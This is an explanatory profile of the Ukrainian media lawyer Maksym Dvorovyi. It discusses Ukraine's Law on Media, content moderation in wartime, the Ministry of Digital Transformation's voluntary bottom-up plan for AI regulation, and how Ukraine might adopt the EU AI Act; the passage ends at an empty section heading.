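# Maksym Dvorovyi on Ukraine's AI regulation and alignment with the EU AI Act

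## Who is Maksym Dvorovyi, and what does he work on?

Maksym Dvorovyi is a Ukrainian lawyer in Kyiv who specialises in media law and the regulation of online platforms. He is senior legal counsel at Digital Security Lab Ukraine (DSLU), a digital rights NGO, and he helped draft Ukraine's 2022 Law on Media. Most of his current work aims to bring Ukrainian rules for media and platforms into line with those of the European Union. Ukraine has applied to join the EU and must adopt EU law before it can join. Since 2024, that law has included the EU AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence, so his work also touches on AI.

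### From broadcasting reform to digital rights

Dvorovyi has worked on media reform since 2015, according to Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Maksym Dvorovyi*. Ukraine was already reforming its media when he started. Parliament passed a law on public service broadcasting in 2014 and another on the ownership of broadcasters in 2015, and the sale of state-funded newspapers began in 2016.

He later wrote a history of these reforms with the human rights lawyer Antonina Cherevko. *Long-Term Investments Pay Dividends in Ukraine* (Cherevko and Dvorovyi, 2022), a working paper for the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA), describes the decade before 2014 as a period of stagnation. Several media bills passed a first reading in parliament and failed at the second. Media owners were comfortable with unclear rules, local authorities liked having subsidised newspapers as mouthpieces, and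 members of parliament protected the oligarchs who sponsored them. In 2022 the two lawyers still saw obstacles, mainly economic ones. Four large media groups with political ties dominated the market, and in return for friendly coverage, parliamentary factions lobbied against laws that threatened the owners' businesses.

Dvorovyi spent part of his early career at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a Ukrainian NGO that began as the Media Law Institute. DW Akademie's *Leading the way* lists his subjects there as broadcast regulation, digital rights, the creation of the public broadcaster and media co-regulation. CEDEM also teaches media law. It is the secretariat for a self-regulatory body that 14 Ukrainian IT companies set up for AI, according to Mezha's *Ethical implementation of AI*.

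He also coordinated the Independent Media Council, which five media NGOs founded at the end of 2015. Its experts gave opinions on possible breaches of the law and of journalistic standards, and the state broadcasting regulator, the National Council, drew on them when deciding whether to punish a broadcaster. Cherevko headed the Independent Media Council from September 2020 to May 2022, so in the 2022 working paper the two are partly assessing a body they helped run. They write that such bodies had no means of enforcement and little tangible effect on how journalists behaved.

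Cherevko and Dvorovyi say media self-regulation was weak because the state put too little pressure on the media to make journalists organise, oligarch owners had no financial reason to bother, the leading players quarrelled, and professional culture was weak. They were writing about newsrooms, a year before Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation outlined a plan to regulate AI by starting with voluntary tools, so this is not their opinion of that plan.

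DW Akademie's undated profile has him working both as a parliamentary assistant and as a lawyer at DSLU. He was legal counsel there by October 2022 and senior legal counsel by 2025. For that year's conference of International Media Support (IMS), a media development organisation, IMS's speaker page *Maksym Dvorovyi* adds several roles:

- He belongs to Ukraine's negotiating group on EU accession, for media and digital transformation.
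- He is helping to draft the law that will bring the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its regulation on online platforms, into Ukrainian law.
- He gives legal support to the Commission on Journalism Ethics, the media's self-regulatory body.
- He has worked as an independent consultant for CIMA, the Council of Europe and UNESCO.

His consulting work includes the Council of Europe's *Legal Opinion on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2025), which he wrote with David Banisar. The opinion is about a bill on "reliable information" and information security.

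DSLU does both practical and legal work. Its staff audit the digital security of journalists, human rights defenders and activists, help them protect accounts and devices, and run trainings. Internews wrote its *Ukraine Digital Threat Landscape Report* (2023), on the threats facing civil society and the media, in close collaboration with the lab. In its legal work, the organisation defends free expression and privacy online and opposes unjustified blocking by corporations and the authorities, according to the Center for Civil Liberties' profile *Digital Security Lab Ukraine*. The same profile lists Tetiana Avdieieva, a senior lawyer at the lab, as a member of the ministry's expert committee on AI. She is Dvorovyi's colleague, but her positions on AI are her own.

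### The Law on Media

Dvorovyi was one of several drafters of the Law on Media, which parliament adopted on 13 December 2022 and which came into force in March 2023. That month, he discussed the law with Cherevko and Nick Benequista of CIMA in the Just Security article *Summit for Democracy*, so the article's praise for the law comes partly from someone who helped write it.

The three explain that the law was one of the requirements for EU membership. Before it, the National Council regulated television and radio, while other bodies registered newspapers and monitored election coverage in print and online. The law gave most of this work to the National Council and added online media, on-demand services and video-sharing platforms. The council can now register these other media and punish them for unlawful content. The law left out individual accounts on services such as YouTube and Twitter.

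As a counterweight, the law introduced co-regulation, a system in which industry and regulator share the work of making and applying rules. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Each sector (audiovisual, print, online and so on) can write a code of conduct that spells out what the law's bans on content mean in practice.
2. The sector can appoint a committee of independent experts, who review complaints under that code.
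3. The regulator receives the committee's recommendation and may depart from it if it finds significant reason to.
4. If it does, the outlet can go to court and use the committee's judgment in its own defence.

The last step is the main change from the Independent Media Council, whose opinions only informed the regulator. Under the new law, an expert finding can help an outlet overturn a penalty, so it is in editors' interest to set up a committee and pay attention to it.

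The law lets the National Council, the media regulator, block some outlets without a court ruling, which set off a major controversy, as the Kyiv Independent reported in *New media law*. Cherevko, Benequista and Dvorovyi report the concern that the president appoints half of the council's members. Changing that would require amending the constitution, which is impossible under martial law, so they say civil society must watch the regulator closely for now, a thin safeguard for a body with blocking powers. They also note that Council of Europe reviewers found the regulator's reach "unusual" but the law largely in line with European standards. In May 2023 CEDEM, Dvorovyi's former employer, joined other groups in a statement that parts of the law threatened media reform and European integration, as CEETV reported in *Media workers concerned over parts of new media law* (2023).

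### Moderation in wartime

Dvorovyi laid out the problem of content moderation, the decisions platforms make about what users may post, after Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021, a year before the full-scale invasion. His post *Трамп, Twitter і ко та бани акаунтів в соцмережах* (in English, roughly "Trump, Twitter and Account Bans") separates four questions: what counts as proper notice that a post is illegal, how fast the platform must act, whether it should remove the post or the whole account, and whose standards it should apply.

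He writes that courts had mostly answered the first two questions, with deadlines ranging from a few hours for terrorist content to a week for milder cases. On the third, he reports that the prevailing view among human rights advocates is that an account ban is a last resort. He thinks the fourth is the hardest, because moderators sometimes have seconds to apply legal tests that are difficult to teach. Twitter seemed to him, at first sight, to have applied international standards correctly. He left open how far a private company should judge speech on its own, and whether states have a duty to make platforms respect human rights.

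In the post, Dvorovyi claims too broadly that platforms lose their legal immunity if they remove content without waiting for a complaint. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects such removals when made in good faith.

The war turned these questions into daily ones. IMS's *Cases and Research from the War in Ukraine* (2025), which Dvorovyi did not write, gives a fair idea of what went wrong:

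- In November 2022 Facebook cut the reach of the news agency RBC-Ukraine after it posted a video of children greeting soldiers of the Azov regiment in liberated Kherson.
- In 2023 automatic filters on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube deleted a journalist's footage of the aftermath of Russian attacks near Kyiv, which contained evidence of war crimes.
- In December 2023 Meta removed the Instagram accounts of Memorial, a project that had published 5,440 accounts of the dead. It restored them in January after users protested.
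- In November 2023 TikTok accounts promised Ukrainians payments that did not exist and steered them to anonymous Telegram channels full of disinformation. TikTok had not responded by the time of the study.

So platforms removed testimony while leaving lies up, and fixing one problem can easily make the other worse. The companion IMS *Guide for Risk Management in the Context of Emergencies* (2025) tells companies to involve local experts in these decisions, and names DSLU and CEDEM as organisations to approach.

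Dvorovyi's wartime arguments begin with an April 2022 article in Just Security, *Ukrainian Journalists Are Winning the “Information War” Russia Is Waging Against Ukraine*, again written with Cherevko and Benequista. Most of it is an appeal for money and equipment for reporters. Towards the end, they call for talks on platform governance to centre on the interests of a free press. They also criticise an idea of free expression that stresses unrestricted online speech, lets disinformation flourish and does little for professional journalism. They argue that a massive, coordinated disinformation campaign "should be viewed as an act of aggression and a prelude to violence", even if it doesn't directly call for violence.

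That goes much further than the 2021 post. The 2022 argument depends on who is organising the campaign and why, whereas an incitement test depends on whether particular words are likely to set off violence. A moderator usually can't tell who is behind a campaign or what they want from a single post, and the article offers no method for finding out. In their 2023 article, the three give the idea a firmer legal basis by asking how Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits "propaganda for war", could be better interpreted and enforced against campaigns like Russia's. But the covenant binds states, so somebody would still have to turn the prohibition into duties for companies.

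Dvorovyi is more cautious when he writes alone. In *Захист прав користувачів цифрових платформ державою* ("State Protection of the Rights of Digital Platform Users"), a 2026 paper, he describes a Ukrainian debate about the use of platforms for terrorist crimes and about the safety of minors. Security officials had called for limits on Telegram. He warns that if foreign platforms ignore Ukrainian law, blocking may be the only measure the state has left, but that it hurts the users it is meant to protect, who lose access to information, their archives and their correspondence. He treats blocking as an extraordinary step that must comply with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, even in wartime.

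### The Brussels effect and candidate status

Dvorovyi is also a doctoral student at the National University of Kyiv-Mohyla Academy, in his second year in 2026. He studies the Brussels effect, which is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, and what it means for platform regulation in Ukraine. The rules can spread because companies apply the European standard everywhere, since making one version of a product is cheaper than making several, or because foreign governments copy the European law.

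Even within the EU, some object to how its regulation is developing. Koltay (2025) argues in *European Union Media and Platform Regulations, the Autonomy of Member States* that the Commission and the European Parliament keep extending their powers over media and platforms at the expense of member states. Ukraine has to adopt the rules without the vote that member states have.

Article 28 of the Law on Media is a good example. In 2018 the EU amended its Audiovisual Media Services Directive to require video-sharing platforms to protect children from harmful material, protect the general public from incitement to violence or hatred, and give users workable ways to report content and to complain. In *Правове регулювання провайдерів цифрових платформ в Україні* ("Legal Regulation of Digital Platform Providers in Ukraine"), a 2025 paper, Dvorovyi shows that Article 28 reproduces these provisions.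 But the regulator registered the first such platforms under Ukrainian jurisdiction only on 20 February 2025, so there was not yet any practice to study.

Dvorovyi observes that platforms tend not to comply with rules or pay fines in markets they find unattractive or consider repressive. If he is right, the commercial half of the Brussels effect is weak in Ukraine, and the country can't rely on the pull of its own market to make a copied law work. Ukrainian legislation also still lacks a comprehensive model for holding platforms to account for their procedures, as Harahata (2026) finds in *Algorithmic Platform Moderation and Freedom of Expression in Ukraine*.

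Ukraine is obliged to copy EU law in any case. The EU accepted the country as a candidate in June 2022. Before joining, a candidate country must bring its law into line with the whole body of EU law, the *acquis*, and show that its courts and regulators can apply the result. Lawyers call this process legal approximation. The DSA and the EU AI Act are EU regulations, which apply directly in member states but not in candidate countries, so until accession Ukraine needs its own laws to the same effect.

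The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Olena Korvat, a Ukrainian legal scholar, describes the aim of the EU's policy as double, to develop the technology and to protect people from it, in *Актуальні питання правового регулювання штучного інтелекту* ("Current Issues in the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence"). The usual summary has four tiers:

| Risk | What the Act does | Example |
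|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the practice | Social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour and treats them unfairly as a result |
| High | Allows the system under strict duties, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Limited | Requires openness towards users | A chatbot, whose users must know they are talking to a machine |
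| Minimal | Adds no specific duties for the system | A spam filter |

The tier depends mostly on what a system is for. A program that sorts email into folders is in the lowest tier, but much the same technology falls under the strict duties when it is sold to employers to sort job applications. General-purpose models, such as those behind well-known chatbots, have a separate set of rules.

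## How does Ukraine's bottom-up plan for AI work, and how has it been judged?

Ukraine plans to give companies voluntary tools for two to three years and then pass a binding law modelled on the EU AI Act. The Ministry of Digital Transformation, which leads the country's AI policy, calls this the bottom-up approach. It first outlined the idea in a short document, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні* (the Roadmap), which it announced on 6 October 2023 in *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023). It gave the details in the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), a consultation document launched on 25 June 2024 with the notice *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024).

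There is no known comment in Ukrainian or English by Dvorovyi or DSLU on either document. However, the ministry's plan names DSLU as one of two NGOs that would pass users' complaints to the big AI companies.

### Two stages

The first stage imposes no new duties. Companies get tools and time, officials study the market and prepare a regulator, and citizens learn about the risks. In the second stage, parliament passes a law that serves the same purpose as the EU AI Act.

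Under the Roadmap, officials would draft the law while companies were still preparing for it. Drafting would begin in 2024, as soon as the EU had adopted its Act. The law could then be introduced in parts, with the most demanding provisions last. A sample timeline in both documents has Ukrainian drafts in 2024, 2026 and 2027, with 20% and 50% of the Act as interim milestones. The ministry ruled out provisions that contradict the Act and rules borrowed from other countries' AI laws, because they could complicate adopting the Act later.

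The EU left Ukraine little choice over the content of its AI rules. According to the ministry's White Paper, at a meeting in April 2024 the EU side told Ukraine and Moldova not to wait until accession to adopt AI rules. It wanted a supervisory body to exist by the day the Act starts to apply directly, and it did not accept the Council of Europe's AI convention as a substitute. But it set no dates for when each provision must take effect, so the ministry can choose the timing.

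### The tools

None of the first-stage tools carries a fine.

| Tool | Who may use it | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment | Any company, and state bodies | No penalty, but no way into the sandbox or the advice platform |
| Regulatory sandbox | Companies the state selects | No penalty |
| Legal advice platform | Companies that have assessed their product | No penalty |
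| Labelling | Any developer or owner of an AI system | The product has no label |
| General and sector guidance | Anyone | No penalty, unless the same conduct breaks an existing law |
| Codes of conduct | Companies that choose to sign | At most, damage to a signatory's reputation |
| Complaints through NGOs | Users of platforms that agree to take part | A platform that declines has no duty to give these complaints priority |

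The assessment comes first because access to other tools depends on it. The Roadmap names HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A company answers questions about its product and gets a rating of low, medium or high impact on human rights. The ministry chose to adapt foreign methods like this to Ukrainian conditions, and promised companies help in applying them because it considers the assessment harder than a privacy assessment. The rating isn't one of the EU AI Act's risk tiers, so a company rated "medium" still has to find out separately which of the Act's duties apply to it.

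The regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which companies test products against the future rules. Experts check each product against all the requirements, using the EU AI Act as the model. The state can't admit every company, so the ministry planned to favour products with a medium or high impact on rights, products of social significance, and small firms and startups. The rest can use the advice platform, which gives them recommendations based on their assessment. They then carry these out with their own lawyers or with law firms working for free. The sandbox is also meant to give officials practice before they have to regulate.

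In its first year, the sandbox received 90 applications to test AI products, and 15 products passed an audit by 23 experts, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. This is reasonable training for officials, but it offers the public little protection, given that a survey the ministry relies on covered 219 AI companies with ties to Ukraine.

To label an AI system, a developer fills in a web form about the system's training data, its algorithms and the range of decisions it can produce. The developer can also describe privacy measures, human checks and steps against bias. It then gets a label to put on its website, with a link to the full disclosure, but the label is not a certification. The ministry compares this to food labelling, though food producers have to list their ingredients, while AI developers decide how much to disclose.

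Of the plan's tools, guidance has produced the most so far. The ministry started with recommendations for the media. With the Ombudsman's office, it also supported *Human Rights in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Shadska, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2024), which explains how to manage AI systems under existing national law and international standards. The title of a later notice on AI in research, *Штучний інтелект ніколи не стане співавтором* ("Artificial Intelligence Will Never Become a Co-author"), is also its main rule. The ministry expects sector guidance to continue after the voluntary stage, because a general law can't cover every question that will come up in a hospital or a newsroom. It acknowledges that guidance can't replace the law, but argues that "we do not currently have a better tool".

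Codes of conduct sit between guidance and law. The ministry offered to write one whenever the industry asked, and suggested checking signatories' compliance through voluntary reports or quarterly meetings. This led to the self-regulatory body of 14 companies for which CEDEM is the secretariat. Its members include Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe and the ride-hailing company Uklon, according to dev.ua.

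A code that relies on reputation suits companies like these, which have well-known names to protect. It has much less influence on a firm that sells employers software for scoring job applicants, who may never hear of the firm. The first companies to sign up probably also needed the least persuading.

### The complaints channel

DSLU comes in with the last tool. The ministry borrowed the idea of a trusted flagger from the DSA. It would work like this:

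1. A user who believes an AI service has violated their rights complains to an NGO that acts as the flagger.
2. The NGO checks the complaint against the platform's own terms of use.
3. If it finds no violation, it refuses the complaint.
4. If it finds one, it sends the complaint straight to the platform, which handles it ahead of others.

In the EU, a national authority appoints the flaggers and the DSA obliges platforms to give their notices priority. In Ukraine, the arrangement depends entirely on platforms agreeing to it. The ministry writes in the White Paper that DSLU and CEDEM had already said they were willing to take part, but it could only make the platforms an open offer.

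The ministry also overstates what the channel can do. It calculates that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Google could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations. But that figure is the companies' combined share of the 2023 market for generative AI models and platforms, which is a poor measure of who gets hurt. The ministry's own examples of dangerous AI include automated decisions about jobs, loans and state aid. A complaint to OpenAI would not help an applicant turned down by a bank's scoring system. Even where the channel does apply, the NGO judges the complaint against terms that the platform wrote.

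### The case for waiting

The ministry's best argument is that Ukraine would struggle to enforce an AI law during the war. It says that a ban and a right to sue don't work well in the digital sector, because the harm continues until an authority orders it to stop. An AI law therefore needs a regulator, which in turn needs staff with rare skills, a separate law on its powers, and money that the ministry thought Ukraine was extremely unlikely to find during the war. The ministry cites the £10 million that the British government planned to spend on preparing its existing regulators for AI. If Ukraine passed the law anyway, the ministry argues, the state could not track all the offenders, and the fines would not be enforced in practice.

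It also argues that lawmakers have no experience to draw on. E-commerce law grew out of ordinary trade law and data protection law has a long history, whereas with AI "we are starting almost from scratch." This is overstated, because courts were familiar with discrimination by employers and unfair refusals by lenders long before either used software to make decisions. The new part is how AI systems work and how hard it is to see inside them.

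The ministry concludes from this that Ukraine should learn from other people's mistakes, and later events have supported this view. In July 2026 the EU signed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", that postponed the Act's heaviest duties, those for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the technology lawyer Vladyslav Kaprytsia describes in *ШІ у вашому продукті* (2026) ("AI in Your Product"). If Ukraine had copied the Act in 2024, it might now be amending its own version. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (March 2026), the Kyiv lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko listed uncertainty over the omnibus among the reasons for what they call a pragmatic approach. That uncertainty can't have been one of the original reasons, since the plan is older than the omnibus, but it is a fair reason to be glad that Ukraine waited.

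Competitiveness is a good reason for Ukraine to copy the EU AI Act, but a weak reason to delay doing so. Of the 219 AI companies in the survey, 125 have their headquarters abroad and 94 in Ukraine, and 34 build joint products or components for other companies' AI. The ministry concludes that Ukraine can't take its own approach to regulation as Britain or Japan can, because its companies depend on foreign markets and need the same rules as their customers.

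Exporters already have to deal with the Act. Kaprytsia explains that it applies to a Ukrainian company if people in the EU use its system's output, and fines for the worst violations go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. He thinks contracts are a bigger worry for most Ukrainian service companies, because European clients pass their own duties down to suppliers. These companies can use the sandbox and the guidance, but a delay in Ukrainian law does little for them. The delay most helps firms whose products affect people in Ukraine but not in the EU.

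The ministry says that most of the businesses it consulted understood the need for the EU's Act and only some were sceptical, but it gives no numbers. The ministry's White Paper cites a Kantar survey in which 45% of Ukrainians wanted a law on AI, 14% were against it and 41% were undecided.

### What people have in the meantime

Anyone harmed by an AI system before Ukraine has an AI law must rely on existing law. Hlib Tymofiiuk, a senior lawyer at the firm EQUITY, lists the rules on personal data, copyright, trade secrets, advertising, employment, contracts and civil liability in *Штучний інтелект: які юридичні ризики бізнесу варто врегулювати вже зараз* (2026) ("Artificial Intelligence: Which Legal Risks Business Should Settle Now"). He thinks AI mainly creates new ways of breaking these rules. For example, an employee who pastes a client's contract into a public chatbot can cause a breach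 even without an AI law.

Data protection law matters most for people affected by AI. It gives them a right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them, and the ministry stresses in the White Paper that this right holds even without an AI law.

Suppose a program ranks job applicants and puts a qualified woman last because past hires were men. She could invoke this right, or the ban on discrimination in employment. But first she has to find out that a program ranked her, and then get enough evidence to show why it ranked her last. The data protection claim is also uncertain, because the employer can argue that a rejection has no legal consequences, or that a manager made the final choice.

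In the same case, the EU AI Act requires the developer to manage risks and document the system before selling it, so these duties apply before anyone has been hurt. Existing Ukrainian law has no equivalent set of duties for AI. *Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* finds that, as of early 2026, regulation was still fragmented and rested on general provisions of civil, information and administrative law.

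Waiting for a regulator before passing a law leaves people to rely mostly on lawsuits, which the ministry itself says are too slow to protect them from digital harm. The ministry gives that slowness as its reason for waiting, which weakens its case. It replies that the voluntary tools protect people indirectly, because having more responsible products on the market makes everyone safer. That may be true on a large scale, but with 15 products through the sandbox, it is mostly a hope.

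The ministry's idea of a law in instalments allowed for a middle course, in which a short first law could have obliged companies to tell people when a machine is making or preparing a decision about them. This would have required little of the state and given the job applicant a basis for going to court while officials were still setting up the regulator. Mysyshyn's October 2024 paper, *Advanced Technologies in the War in Ukraine*, also combines tools with law, recommending impact assessments and sandboxes together with AI and data protection laws that match EU standards.

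### From plan to draft law

If counted from the Roadmap, the voluntary stage should have ended between October 2025 and October 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, again promised in his foreword to the White Paper that there would be no mandatory rules for two to three years, which moved the end of that stage to between mid-2026 and mid-2027.

He also wrote there that the next step was to harmonise Ukrainian law with EU law, and that identical rules would attract investors. By contrast, he said at a public event a year later, on 18 June 2025, that Ukraine lacked the kind of developed AI market that needs strict regulation, and that it would be difficult to regulate AI the way the EU does (NV, *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules*, 2025). He accepted that businesses need some legal framework. Under the EU's position from April 2024, Ukraine could phase the rules in, but a small market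 would hardly justify dropping the strict ones.

EU accession talks then pushed the plan forward. In March 2026 Ukraine received the European Commission's conditions for all the negotiating clusters, which included harmonising its AI rules with the EU's. In April it approved a national programme for adapting its laws, which provides for a separate law on AI. A working group on the bill first met in June, according to Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The ministry called the preparation and self-regulation stage a success and said the law would align Ukraine's rules with the EU's.

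The voluntary stage lasted about as long as planned, but drafting of the law, which was supposed to overlap with it, began roughly two years late. The drafting group has more than 100 members, including members of parliament, officials, NGOs and Ukrainian and foreign experts. At their first meeting, they discussed why Ukraine needs a law and the bill's concept and structure, and heard a report on preparations for the regulator. The ministry wanted the law ready by the end of the year, which is very fast for a group of that size starting from a concept.

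Oleksii Kostenko, who heads a laboratory on technology and law at Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences, objects to the EU model because the EU wrote its Act for peaceful uses of AI, while Ukraine uses AI to guide drones and defend against Russian attacks. He wants the law to favour technology that makes defence cheaper than attack, such as an interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a missile worth a million, as the news site Status reports in *Європейські закони про ШІ не підходять Україні* (2026) ("European AI Laws Do Not Suit Ukraine"). His objection is somewhat weaker because both the EU's Act and the ministry's plan exclude military AI. His other demand fits the European model well. He wants the law to set clear limits on how the authorities use AI, so that defence technology doesn't lead to excessive state control.

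Health officials have also been working on their own bill, which covers AI in medicine. The health minister, Viktor Liashko, discussed it with the head of parliament's health committee, according to the government notice *МОЗ пропонує врегулювати в Україні застосування штучного інтелекту в медичній сфері* ("Health Ministry Proposes to Regulate the Use of AI in Medicine"). If both bills go ahead, someone will have to make sure hospitals don't face two sets of duties for the same diagnostic system.

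The law firm CMS wrote in *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine* that it expected the general bill to reach parliament in the fourth quarter of 2026. By early December no draft appeared to be public or on parliament's register. Even if the bill arrives before the new year, parliament still has to pass it, and the ministry has said that some of the bill's duties will take effect only later. Ukraine also has little reason to apply the strictest duties before the EU does, so it may well be 2028 before a company that sells high-risk AI only in Ukraine could be fined under an AI law.

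## How can Ukraine adopt the EU AI Act and keep its human-rights safeguards?

Ukraine can copy most of the EU AI Act's bans, duties and rights into its own law before it joins the EU, but not the EU institutions that help enforce them. Until then it needs its own substitute, above all a regulator that the government can't instruct, because otherwise officials could ignore the safeguards meant to restrain them.

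### A law that assumes membership

An EU directive sets a result and leaves each state to write its own law to achieve it, so a candidate country can write that law before it joins. A regulation applies directly in member states, and its text relies on things a non-member lacks.

If Ukraine were in the EU, a Ukrainian company that makes software for ranking job applicants would register the product in an EU database, put a CE mark on it and sell it in every member state. National authorities would warn each other if the product turned out to be dangerous. If Ukraine's parliament copied the AI Act's articles on these procedures word for word today, it would create a mark that doesn't give access to the EU market, a duty to register in a database that Ukraine doesn't control, and tasks for the European Commission, over which Ukraine has no authority.

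In *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis*, a report for the digital rights organisation SHARE Foundation, Krivokapić and Muftić (2026) trace the problem to the accession process. The EU designed that process when most of its law came in directives, and it offers no official guidance on how to prepare for a regulation. Governments have to guess whether to reproduce a regulation's effects, imitate the EU-level bodies or do as little as possible until they join. The report credits Dvorovyi with an expert contribution, but the arguments are Krivokapić and Muftić's.

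### Ways of copying

Krivokapić and Muftić describe three drafting methods:

- **Transposition** puts the EU wording into national law word for word.
- **Pre-formulation** writes the same obligations in the country's own legal terms.
- **Referencing** makes the national law point to the EU act. The authors consider this rare and hard to use, partly because of constitutional limits.

None of these can make a regulation apply directly, so the authors recommend "functional alignment", in which the country removes rules that contradict EU law, adopts compatible definitions and procedures, and sets up the bodies it will need. It also prepares "stand-by" acts, which take effect on the day of accession.

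How much of an EU regulation to copy early depends partly on who enforces it. National authorities enforce nearly all of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so Krivokapić and Muftić want candidate countries to adopt it in full. They also think these countries can't feasibly align with the EU's other digital laws without it, which suggests that Ukraine needs data protection of that standard before an AI law, or at least alongside it. The Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, so there is little point in copying it early.

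The AI Act, like the DSA, splits supervision between national authorities, which oversee most AI systems, and the Commission, which oversees the providers of general-purpose models. The two authors advise candidate countries to set up the national supervision but not to take on the Commission's role. A Ukrainian regulator would then inspect a bank's credit-scoring system but not supervise the model behind ChatGPT.

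The digital omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcing the Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If Ukraine's drafters work from the 2024 text, they will give their regulator the wrong share of the enforcement work.

The expected date of accession matters too. Krivokapić and Muftić mostly recommend stand-by acts for Montenegro and Albania, which are close to joining. Serbia and others could wait a decade to join, so they may need temporary laws. Ukraine and Moldova have fast political timetables and overstretched institutions. For them, Krivokapić and Muftić suggest a hybrid approach of adopting the most urgent parts of the AI Act now, building institutions quickly and leaving the rest for later.

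The hybrid approach is sensible, but it leaves Ukraine with most of the hard choices. The paper's examples of urgent areas are mainly disinformation, elections and the media, not AI. Its table of recommendations has rows for near and distant accession but none for the hybrid. The paper is firmer about the limits of flexibility. A country may not weaken core rights or replace real enforcement with a law that only looks European.

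Dvorovyi's own papers on adopting EU digital law are about platforms. It took about two years for the first platform to be registered under Article 28 of the Law on Media, which suggests that copying the text of EU law is quicker than putting it into practice.

### The regulator comes first

Dvorovyi also belongs to an IMS-coordinated expert group on platform regulation. The group's first publication, IMS's *Recommendations for Moldovan and Ukrainian legislators and regulators for mitigating systemic risk* (2025), puts an independent regulator ahead of any law modelled on the DSA. For example, parliament rather than the executive should designate the regulator, which should control its own budget. The group warns against capture by platforms or politicians, and against concentrating power in one regulator that nobody oversees. Not every member necessarily agrees with every point.

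In March 2026 the Commission told candidate countries that they were "neither asked nor required to implement national legislation that fully mimics the DSA" before accession. They should aim for "operational readiness", a term it did not define in detail. The next month, *Operational Readiness for DSA Alignment* (Rud, Burdiak and colleagues, 2026) proposed a definition in the form of a twelve-element checklist. Dvorovyi is one of its 15 contributing authors, who worked on different sections, so no single item can be attributed to him.

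The checklist is practical. Among other things, it asks whether:

- national law bars anyone from giving the regulator instructions
- the law protects the regulator's leaders from arbitrary dismissal
- the regulator has a staffing plan and money
- officials have mapped the services they will regulate
- a law is ready that switches on the main duties at accession

The December advice is to set up the regulator before passing the law, while the April checklist includes a law that designates the regulator. Parliament could follow both by first passing a short law on the regulator and introducing companies' duties later.

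The group was writing about platforms, so applying its advice to AI is an inference, not a position that it or Dvorovyi has taken. The case for an independent regulator is, if anything, stronger for AI, because the state is a major user of the riskiest systems. An AI regulator will have to inspect the police, the welfare offices and perhaps the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which promotes AI and builds the state's digital services. Putting the regulator under that ministry would be a mistake. The AI Act also requires national authorities to act independently and impartially.

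Mapping, staffing and a law that takes effect at accession would also work for AI. The checklist's advice on trusted flaggers and out-of-court dispute bodies has no direct equivalent, because the AI Act creates neither. Ukraine also cannot assume that the Commission will be as relaxed about AI as it is about the DSA, because in 2024 the EU side told Ukraine not to wait until accession to adopt AI rules.

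### What the safeguards are, and when they start

The AI Act's bans are the easiest safeguard to adopt early, because they are short and most of them can work without any EU body. They cover, among other things, social scoring, most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet.

The fundamental rights impact assessment takes more work. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, they must:

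1. describe how, how long and how often they will use it
2. identify the groups of people it is likely to affect and the harm it could do them
3. explain how humans will oversee it
4. plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain
5. notify the supervisory authority of the results

The authority doesn't have to approve the assessment, so a careless one can go unchallenged unless someone there reads it. The requirement is still an improvement on Ukraine's current assessment tool, which is voluntary.

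The Act is weakest on remedies. Anyone can complain to the supervisory authority, and people can demand an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. If a program ranked a job applicant last, she would have the right to learn what role it played in the decision. But the Act gives her no right to compensation, which she would have to seek under other laws.

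Human rights groups wanted the Act to go further. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a coalition statement, called for firmer limits on unacceptable uses and better protection for migrants. In a separate statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Amnesty urged countries outside the EU to learn from the Act's failures. Ukraine can only partly do so, because as a candidate for EU membership it has to adopt the Act, including its gaps. It has some room to add safeguards on biometrics, since the Act expressly allows states to pass stricter rules on identifying people at a distance.

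The timing of all this depends on the omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. These are now the main dates:

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Openness about chatbots and deepfakes |
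| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and border control, including the fundamental rights impact assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law |

The December 2026 dates come from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The new bans cover "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported when negotiators reached the deal. The bans already bind companies and police forces in the EU, while the impact assessment is still a year away. Ukraine could introduce its own bans as soon as its law passes and delay the assessment without falling behind the EU.

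### Defence, national security and the Council of Europe

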